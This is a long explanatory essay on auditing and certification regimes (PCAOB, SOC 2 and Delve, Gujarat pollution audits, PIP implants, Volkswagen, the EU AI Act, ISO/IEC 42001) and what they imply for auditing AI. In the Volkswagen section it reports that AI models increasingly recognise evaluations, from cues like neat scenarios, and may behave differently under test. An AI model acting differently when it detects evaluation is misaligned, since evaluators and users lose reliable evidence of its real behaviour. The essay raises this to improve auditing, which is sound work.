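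The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in one year. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspectors' superiors became more lenient. The writer calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent.

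The calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspections became softer or inspectors changed which audits they picked. The other evidence for leniency is circumstantial. A year earlier, the PCAOB had dated all four firms' reports the same day and published a study of the improvement. This time the dates were spread over nine weeks, and the board published no such study. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the writer suspects that the board removed some but admits that this is speculation. The law keeps the challenges confidential, so investors can't check, although directors who hire a Big Four firm can ask to see its draft report.

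### The PCAOB under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate dropped the measure. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. The fee that public companies and brokers pay to fund the board fell by 18.4 per cent to $306 million.

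The PCAOB's new board has proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also wants inspectors to look at a firm's whole system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits (Accounting Today, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). A good system should produce good audits, but inspectors can confirm that it does only by examining some of the audit files.

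In November the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the board intends to concentrate its investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Auditors who sign without evidence but happen to be right would then get less attention, because they cause no such damage.

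Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. It would have more authority than a voluntary association, but a government that wanted less auditing could replace its leaders or cut its budget, as the SEC has done at the PCAOB.

### SOC 2 and the allegations against Delve

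Technology companies often show customers a *SOC 2* report, in which an independent accountant reports on how the company protects its systems and data. The company's managers describe the system and assert in writing that its controls meet set criteria, which always cover security and can include others, such as availability and privacy. The accountant then examines the evidence and gives an opinion.

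A Type I SOC 2 report, like METR's, covers only the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Neither type covers whether a model is biased or what data it was trained on, so a developer could receive a clean SOC 2 opinion even if it had trained its model on pirated books.

Start-ups such as Delve, founded in 2023, sell software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve of mass-producing the results. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company gave customers invented board minutes and test records, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and relied on firms that signed without checking. The writer also says Delve offered each new customer a ready-made public page of security measures before the customer had done any work.

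According to the consultancy Development Corporate, 99.8 per cent of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, 2026) describes allegations that some conclusions were ready before the period under examination had ended.

Delve denies faking anything. It says in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it only organises evidence and provides a draft report, which customers can edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and sign the final opinion. It describes the supposedly fake evidence as templates. In April, Delve's founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported.

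Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, since accountants use standard phrases and Delve admits using templates. The same nonsensical sentences in hundreds of businesses' reports are harder to explain. Confirmation that audits were finished before the period they covered had ended would be more damaging, because an auditor can't finish testing six months of security before the six months are over. Delve itself says a draft exists before the auditor tests the controls. This is harmless if the draft only describes the system, but not if it already includes the auditor's findings.

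Delve later said it had removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits. Its chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. These statements support the complaint that some auditors did poor work, but don't establish that Delve fabricated evidence. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

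The price should have worried customers. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audit. A middleman that brings an auditor hundreds of customers can also put more pressure on the auditor than any single customer could.

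In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body that sets the rules for SOC 2, joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in announcing a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of these systems.

### Gujarat's pollution audits

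The High Court of Gujarat introduced outside pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections weren't working. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who would visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution board. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their licence for false reports. Each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

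The audits were still unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Some 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Some factories were cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under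 the limit was cheaper than measuring.

After Enron, Congress rejected a proposal to make companies change their audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the SEC had testified in favour of it. Gujarat had such a requirement in its three-year rule, but a new auditor had the same reason to please the factory as the old one.

### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

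- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

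Under the old system, about 29 per cent of pollution readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, but far fewer than before.

Better auditors could have joined the new system while worse ones stayed in the old. To rule this out, the researchers looked at audit firms that worked in both, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution under the new system, which suggests that the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or character.

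About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest factories improved most. They faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the pollution board saved those penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that each part depends on the others. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient ones would win business even with some re-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor would skimp on the work if the fee didn't cover it.

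Paying auditors differently can make their reports more honest, but the new system didn't lead more factories to submit audits. About 30 per cent of factories in the sample didn't submit one in a given year, with no significant difference between the two groups. Some may not have needed to, just as some New York employers may not need a bias audit.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. The closest match in AI to the Gujarat audits is checking a claim about how a system behaves. A second laboratory could repeat a random 20 per cent of the error-rate tests on face-recognition systems, or recalculate 20 per cent of New York's impact ratios, and compare its results with the auditor's. The State Comptroller's review of New York's enforcement showed how much a second check can find.

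Re-checks deter cheating best when each auditor does many audits. If an auditor fakes the results for 15 factories and each has a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, the chance that none is re-checked is under 4 per cent. An auditor who fakes a single AI developer's review has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a re-check. With so few frontier developers, a regulator would have to re-check most of the audits to deter cheating. Repeating an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, while engineers could re-check a factory's pollution in a short visit.

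Random assignment would also be difficult for AI audits. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that all measured the same pollutants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations that evaluate frontier AI, many of which specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could easily pick an auditor without the relevant expertise.

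It is often unclear what a re-check of a claim about training data would measure. In Gujarat, engineers could re-check an audit by sampling the same chimney ten days later, without asking the factory for its records. But a second auditor checking whether a developer left pirated books off its list would probably get the same files as the first, and both could miss the books. The Gujarat reform gave auditors a reason to report what they could already measure, but not a way to find a chimney that a factory had hidden.

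The cleaner air and water also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, the pollution board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the factories at least once. California's training-data law doesn't name an enforcer, so a more honest audit of a developer's summary might change little.

### Other ways to pay an AI auditor

Organisations that assess AI get most of their money from donations and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for those companies' contracts may approve whatever they are shown. Credit ratings offer some evidence for this concern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the first agency had more business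 at stake.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which would work best.

An insurer that covers an AI company's losses could pay for the audit. It would lose money if the auditor missed a serious risk, so it should want the audit to be accurate. Two of the paper's coauthors work for the AICPA's partner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this approach. The main objection is that insurers care most about the losses they have agreed to cover. A policy might cover a model deleting a customer's files but exclude copyright claims, which would give the insurer little reason to fund a search for pirated books. If the policy capped the payment for a catastrophe, the insurer would also have little reason to worry about damage far above the cap. Insurers also compete for customers,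 and one that required a less strict audit might win more of them.

A regulator could pay auditors from a central pool, which is closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat. The developer could no longer reward a favourable report with another contract. But the auditor would have to please the regulator, which might not want to hear that a system it had approved was unsafe. The pool would also need a secure source of money. The researchers in Gujarat raised money for a two-year study, and the PCAOB's cuts show that even an established watchdog can lose funds.

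An industry levy would provide a steadier income, and Brundage and colleagues think that even a small one could pay for many more audits. If ten developers each needed a $1 million AAL-2 audit every year, the levy would have to raise $10 million a year, about a thirtieth of what the PCAOB collects. The difficulty is deciding who controls the money, because if the largest developers ran the industry body, they could still choose lenient auditors together. Equal fees would also be a much heavier burden on a start-up than on Google.

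Large business customers could pay instead, particularly in sectors such as health care. A hospital that uses AI to write medical notes has good reason to want an accurate error rate, but less reason to pay for checks on training data or on research models it will never use. Each hospital would also prefer another to pay, since all of them could read the published result. An auditor that answered to the hospitals would be working for the product's users, which could make it a second party in ISO/IEC's terms.

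Combining these sources would make auditors less dependent on any one payer. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. But none of these payment models would give an auditor access. Even if a central fund had paid METR's investigators at OpenAI, they would still have needed a legal right to search the training data without the company's consent.

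## Product certifiers: breast implants and diesel cars

European law required makers of medical devices to let their certifier carry out any inspection it needed, and the certifier could visit without notice. The German company TÜV Rheinland therefore had a stronger right of access to the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) than METR had to OpenAI. Yet for more than seven years TÜV Rheinland failed to notice that PIP was filling breast implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. Volkswagen deceived its checkers differently, by selling diesel cars that detected the official emissions test.

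### What TÜV Rheinland certified

A *notified body* is a certifier, usually a private company, that an EU member state has designated to check products against EU law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland in this role. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, described the work in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's *quality system*, which covered how the company designed, made and checked its implants, in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It also examined the design file for the silicone implants and certified the design in 2004 and 2009. These approvals allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants, declaring that they met EU rules.

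The file named one filling, a gel from the American supplier NuSil. Criminal investigators later established that PIP began using a different gel in October 2002, the month TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. PIP showed the auditors a design file, batch records and manufacturing instructions that all described the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland was therefore checking a practice claim, that PIP followed its procedures, mainly against documents PIP had written. A patient would more naturally take the CE mark to mean that the implant contained the right gel.

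### How PIP hid the gel

PIP deleted records of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database. Its employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming, and TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance. An auditor who picked orders from the database and traced them to the warehouse would have found nothing wrong, because a sample can't include records the company has deleted.

PIP didn't invent purchases of NuSil gel, so its records showed a sharp fall in these purchases from 2002 and none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. If each held 300 grams of gel, PIP would have needed 6 tonnes. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. They could have found the problem by comparing gel purchases with implants produced, or by asking NuSil how much it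 had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP made several kinds of implant, bought many raw materials, including other NuSil silicones, and could have been using up old stock. These complications might well have hidden a shortfall of 10 per cent, but they are a poor reason for not asking about a year with no purchases at all.

French health inspectors visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that it had made many implants with the wrong gel. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, according to Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). TÜV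 Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable". According to an official report it cited, the implants' rupture rate was about average until 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009.

### The court rulings

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have discovered the substitution if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. German courts had rejected similar claims, while a French court had accepted them, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

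The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients can claim damages to each country's law.

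Under this standard, a certifier that checks very little is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look further. The French courts partly avoided this problem by holding TÜV Rheinland to its own account of what it had checked. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the Cour de cassation ruled in 2018 that the auditors should have investigated further because they said they had checked PIP's raw-material records. Listing procedures in an attestation can therefore expose a checker to liability as well as inform readers.

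The French litigation lasted more than a decade. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). The 2018 ruling overturned that decision and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found the company liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

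The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled on a larger group of claims. It accepted those of 13,456 women and rejected those of another 6,205 because their documents didn't show that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the award at €3,000 per successful claimant, or about €40 million in total.

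In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case. It agreed that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. But it cancelled the damages because the appeal court had contradicted itself by blaming TÜV Rheinland for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, while also thinking that the auditors should have spotted the anomaly in November 2004. The case went to an appeal court in Lyon, which had to settle what TÜV Rheinland owed. The Cour de cassation ruled on the certifier's liability again in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect.

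### Surprise visits, for implants and for data

The EU replaced its old rules on medical devices with Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. It required notified bodies to audit manufacturers every year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test a sample of devices or check the manufacturing process. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, they also had to check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matched the number of devices made. PIP used the wrong gel for more than seven years, so a certifier on this schedule would have made at least one unannounced visit in that time.

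A developer could hide some of its training data in much the same way. If it licensed a large archive of books but also trained on pirated novels stored elsewhere, a certifier could trace dozens of the licensed books from contract to training run and find nothing wrong.

Comparing quantities would reveal less about an AI developer's training data than it would have about PIP's gel. In 2004 none of the gel PIP bought came from the approved supplier, whereas even 100,000 pirated novels would be too small a share of a large model's training data to stand out. There may also be no supplier like NuSil to ask.

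Surprise visits would also be less effective, because a developer can delete or transfer a folder of novels in minutes, whereas drums of silicone are bulky and slow to move. A laboratory can analyse the gel in an implant, but tests on a finished model often can't show whether a particular book was in its training data. A certifier checking training data would therefore have to depend more on records than TÜV Rheinland did, and would need records that the developer couldn't edit without being detected.

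### Cars that recognised the test

American regulators tested a car's emissions in a laboratory, with its wheels on rollers and a driver following a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

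The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, exposed the gap by commissioning West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well, so neither the portable equipment nor ordinary driving could easily explain the Volkswagen results.

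Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator retested them and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's code or cooperation to refute its claim. The claim was about how the cars behaved, so the researchers could measure the same cars in conditions that the software didn't detect as a test. PIP's certifier had a right to inspect the factory but relied on what the company showed it.

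AI models can also behave differently when they detect an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The clues might include an implausibly neat scenario or a question that resembles a published benchmark. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. A developer could therefore mislead its customers even if it reported its test results honestly.

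Testing a model under ordinary conditions is also harder than road-testing a car. Volkswagen's software used a few simple signals to detect emissions tests, so testers could avoid detection on almost any ordinary journey. An evaluator who disguises a test as everyday work can't be sure that the model won't detect it. Records of real use would be the best evidence, but the developer holds these and has to protect its customers' privacy. An evaluator can at least give a model the same task as an obvious test and as a disguised one, then compare the results. A large gap would be a warning sign, though a small one might mean only that the model detected both tests.

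### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some of the systems it classes as *high-risk*. How *conformity assessment*, the check that a product meets the rules before it goes on sale, is done depends on the type of system. The table includes the dates set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
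|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied recognised standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or AI that is itself such a product | Whoever the law on that product requires, which can be a notified body or the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |
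| General-purpose models | Nobody, under this procedure; separate rules apply | Not applicable |

The developer of a hiring tool like those audited in New York can therefore assess its own product. The act's biometric category excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, such as software that matches a selfie to an identity card. If such software were high-risk, the company selling it could also assess its own product.

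Manufacturers of regulated products also keep any right they have to assess their own products. If that right depends on following recognised product standards, they must also follow recognised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment clarifies that adding an AI safety component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body.

The act gives notified bodies more access than most outside reviewers of AI have had. They can see the full training, validation and testing datasets, and can examine the model itself if other evidence isn't enough. But the developer supplies those datasets. The act provides for periodic audits and extra tests but has no equivalent of the device law's compulsory surprise visits or its comparison of materials with finished products. Developers of medical AI should still get surprise visits, because their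 products also fall under device law.

Developers normally choose and pay their notified body, as PIP did. The 2026 amendment makes an exception for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body that acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer still pays the notified body directly. Like the Gujarat experiment, this takes the choice of checker away from the company being checked, but it doesn't include the experiment's random assignment or independent re-checks.

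### A shortage of designated bodies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system on the market before its new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling units of the same model. A biometric system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a notified body examining it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

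Few certifiers, if any, have been designated as notified bodies under the AI Act. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric AI. DEKRA, a German certifier, says it was the first to receive accreditation from the same council. An accredited certifier can act as a notified body only after a member state designates it, and neither company mentions a designation in its announcement.

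Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. That would leave about 18 months to designate the bodies and assess every medical AI product before the rules apply. Team-NB considers this unlikely to be enough. As a stopgap, notified bodies that already check regulated products may assess the AI in them if their existing designation covers certain requirements of the act. These bodies must apply for designation under the act by 28 January 2028.

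## Accrediting the certifiers: ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

Notified bodies assess products because EU law requires it. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can also voluntarily hire a certifier to examine how it manages the technology. The certifier compares the organisation's *AI management system* (its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI) with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO's *Information technology* (2023) describes as suitable for organisations of any size or type.

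Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification from Schellman Compliance, an American firm. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which assesses certifiers, had accredited Schellman.

### Who checks whom

| Link | Example | What it checks | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | Schellman | The developer's management system | The developer's certificate |
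| National accreditation body | ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain, RvA in the Netherlands | The certifier's competence, impartiality and procedures | The certifier's accreditation |
| International recognition agreement | Global Accreditation Cooperation | The accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another | An accreditation body's place in the agreement |

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Their auditors first read the company's documents, then check whether the company follows them. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a smaller *surveillance audit* in each of the first two. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently breaks the requirements or refuses an audit. If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the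 certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the checklist it uses to review certifiers that want to certify AI management systems. The checklist, titled *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, lists the requirements clause by clause. The certifier writes down which of its documents meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark yes or no and add comments. This step covers only documents, but certifiers must also require their clients to accept observers from the accreditation body during audits.

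Accreditation applies to one standard at a time. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* explains that the firm is an ANAB-accredited certifier but isn't yet accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer who checked only whether ANAB had accredited the firm could miss this.

According to the training certifier TRECCERT, the Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced two older bodies in January 2026, one for certification and one for laboratories. Its members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a Dutch customer can rely on a certificate from an American certifier.

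Nobody above Schellman in this chain examines Anthropic's models. ANAB could withdraw Schellman's accreditation for careless work, but Schellman makes the decisions about Anthropic's certificate.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general rules with requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The table draws on NABCB's checklist, where the additions are in red.

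| Subject | General rules (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Added for AI (ISO/IEC 42006) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor competence | The certifier sets its own criteria for each field. | Each auditor needs university-level education or training, four years' work in IT or data protection, at least one year's work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training and recent audit experience. |
| Audit time | The certifier decides how long an audit needs and records why. | The certifier must use a set method of calculation and can't go below the result. Problems found during the audit get extra time. |
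| Impartiality | The certifier can't offer management-system consultancy, or internal audits to clients it certifies. | It also can't advise those clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or rename an internal audit an "inspection". |
| Technical experts | They can advise the auditors but can't act as auditors, and an auditor must accompany them. | The audit team must itself understand AI methods such as machine learning. |
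| Outsourcing | The certifier can't outsource audits to a consultancy. | It can't outsource audits at all. |

Auditors need only one year of work related to AI, so someone who spent a year helping a bank install a chatbot could lead part of an audit at a company that trains frontier models. The rules partly compensate for this by requiring the team as a whole to cover the technical areas in the certificate's scope. Technical experts can fill gaps in the auditors' knowledge, but the general rules exclude their hours from the official audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 seems to relax this, because its calculated times include both the audit team and any experts on site.

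Team leaders normally need experience under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This covers failures in certifying the management system, not product liability, so it is unlikely to compensate someone harmed by a certified company's faulty model.

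### The first certifiers and their clients

Schellman announced its accreditation on 24 September 2024 (Schellman, 2024). It was the first certifier ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, after an eight-month process, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate that November, Google Cloud in December, Anthropic in January 2025 and Microsoft, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, in March.

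All these companies obtained certification before ISO and IEC published the special rules for AI auditors. Later surveillance audits should have applied the newer requirements, but customers can't see the details of those audits. AWS reported only that it had completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings". Its certification originally covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models.

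By March 2026 the British certifier BSI had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, UKAS and RvA, and called itself the first to have all three. One accreditation should be enough under the international agreement. But BSI (2026) said that accreditation from ANAB, the American body, would give confidence to the US market, which suggests that some customers still prefer a certifier approved by their own country's body.

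BSI also reported that 26 per cent of organisations in its research were taking steps to align with the standard. This falls well short of certification, and BSI sells both the standard and the certification. When ISO/IEC 42006 came out, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and a shortage of qualified auditors. It said hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves.

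### Reading a certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software that automates office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) certifies Automation Anywhere's AI management system from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028.

The certificate covers all AI-based automation products that Automation Anywhere delivers to customers, including those that use its own models and those that use outside language models through services such as Azure OpenAI. It specifies products hosted in cloud accounts that the company manages, so a copy that a customer runs on its own servers appears to fall outside the scope. It also lists the San José headquarters and the departments involved, some of which, such as legal and human resources, are only "restricted inclusions".

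In its *statement of applicability*, Automation Anywhere lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out others. The certificate refers to version 1.2 of this document, dated 4 June 2025, but doesn't reproduce it, so a customer who wants to know whether the company has controls for bias or data sources has to ask for the statement.

According to its small print, the certificate doesn't imply that any of the company's products, processes or services are certified, even those within its scope. The mention of Azure OpenAI therefore means that Automation Anywhere's procedures cover its use of these models. A-LIGN hasn't certified the models, and Automation Anywhere probably couldn't show A-LIGN what they were trained on.

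Of the eight parts of a full attestation, the certificate includes the criteria, scope, conclusion, signature and expiry date. It doesn't describe what A-LIGN's auditors examined or how strong their assurance is. The general rules require a fuller report with a warning that the auditors saw only a sample of the evidence, but that report goes to the client and is normally confidential.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can cover very different activities. The certificate for the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers its use of AI in developing software, consulting and running its own business. It also includes a statement, required by ISO/IEC 42006, that it doesn't "authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

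Anthropic provides its certificate through its online Trust Center. Its help pages list the certification among the credentials for commercial products and refer users of its consumer products to a separate page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the name of the standard and the date of the entry, but no scope or controls.

### What it confirms about a model

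If the company that sells the face matcher obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certificate would support "We followed our safety policy" better than the company's other original claims, because the second stage of the audit tests whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. But the auditors would have checked only a sample of its records, which might not include those for this release.

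Certification would give much weaker support to the claim of equal error rates. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, says in *ISO 42001:2023* that certification puts controls in place for data provenance and for monitoring bias. But a company can monitor bias properly and still find a lot of it. The standard also "does not mandate specific AI controls", as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* points out. One vendor could cap the gap in error rates between groups at 0.1 percentage points and another at 2 points, and both could be certified if they had justified their targets and managed the risk accordingly.

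To check a developer's claim that it trained on "no customer data", auditors might examine the procedure for approving datasets without searching the datasets themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a company tell the certifier in advance that it won't share certain material, and gives source code and raw data as examples. The certifier must refuse to start if it can't do an adequate audit without that material. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, and the standard's list of what a certificate must include doesn't call for a note of what was withheld.

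Companies nevertheless describe their products as certified. In IBM's announcement, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist accurately wrote that IBM had earned the certification for the management system of its Granite language models. But IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* counts the Granite models themselves among the first language models "to earn ISO 42001 certification". TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then reported that the models "are ISO 42001 certified". A buyer could easily take this to mean that someone had tested Granite 4.0 for bias or checked its training data.

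The general rules forbid clients from suggesting that the certifier has certified a product. The certifier, which the client pays, must act on misleading statements and can ask for a correction, suspend the certificate or go to court.

### The case for accredited certification

The main advantage of this system is that a company can already hire an accredited certifier for an outside check on its management of AI. By contrast, New York has no list of approved bias auditors, and METR's reviews depend on individual agreements with developers. A multinational company can also use one certificate in many countries.

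The certifier must return regularly to check whether the company still qualifies for its certificate, which can be revoked. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, although in exceptional cases the company can have some details withheld, for example for security reasons. The public can complain about a certified company, and the certifier must consider whether the complaint reveals a weakness in the company's management system.

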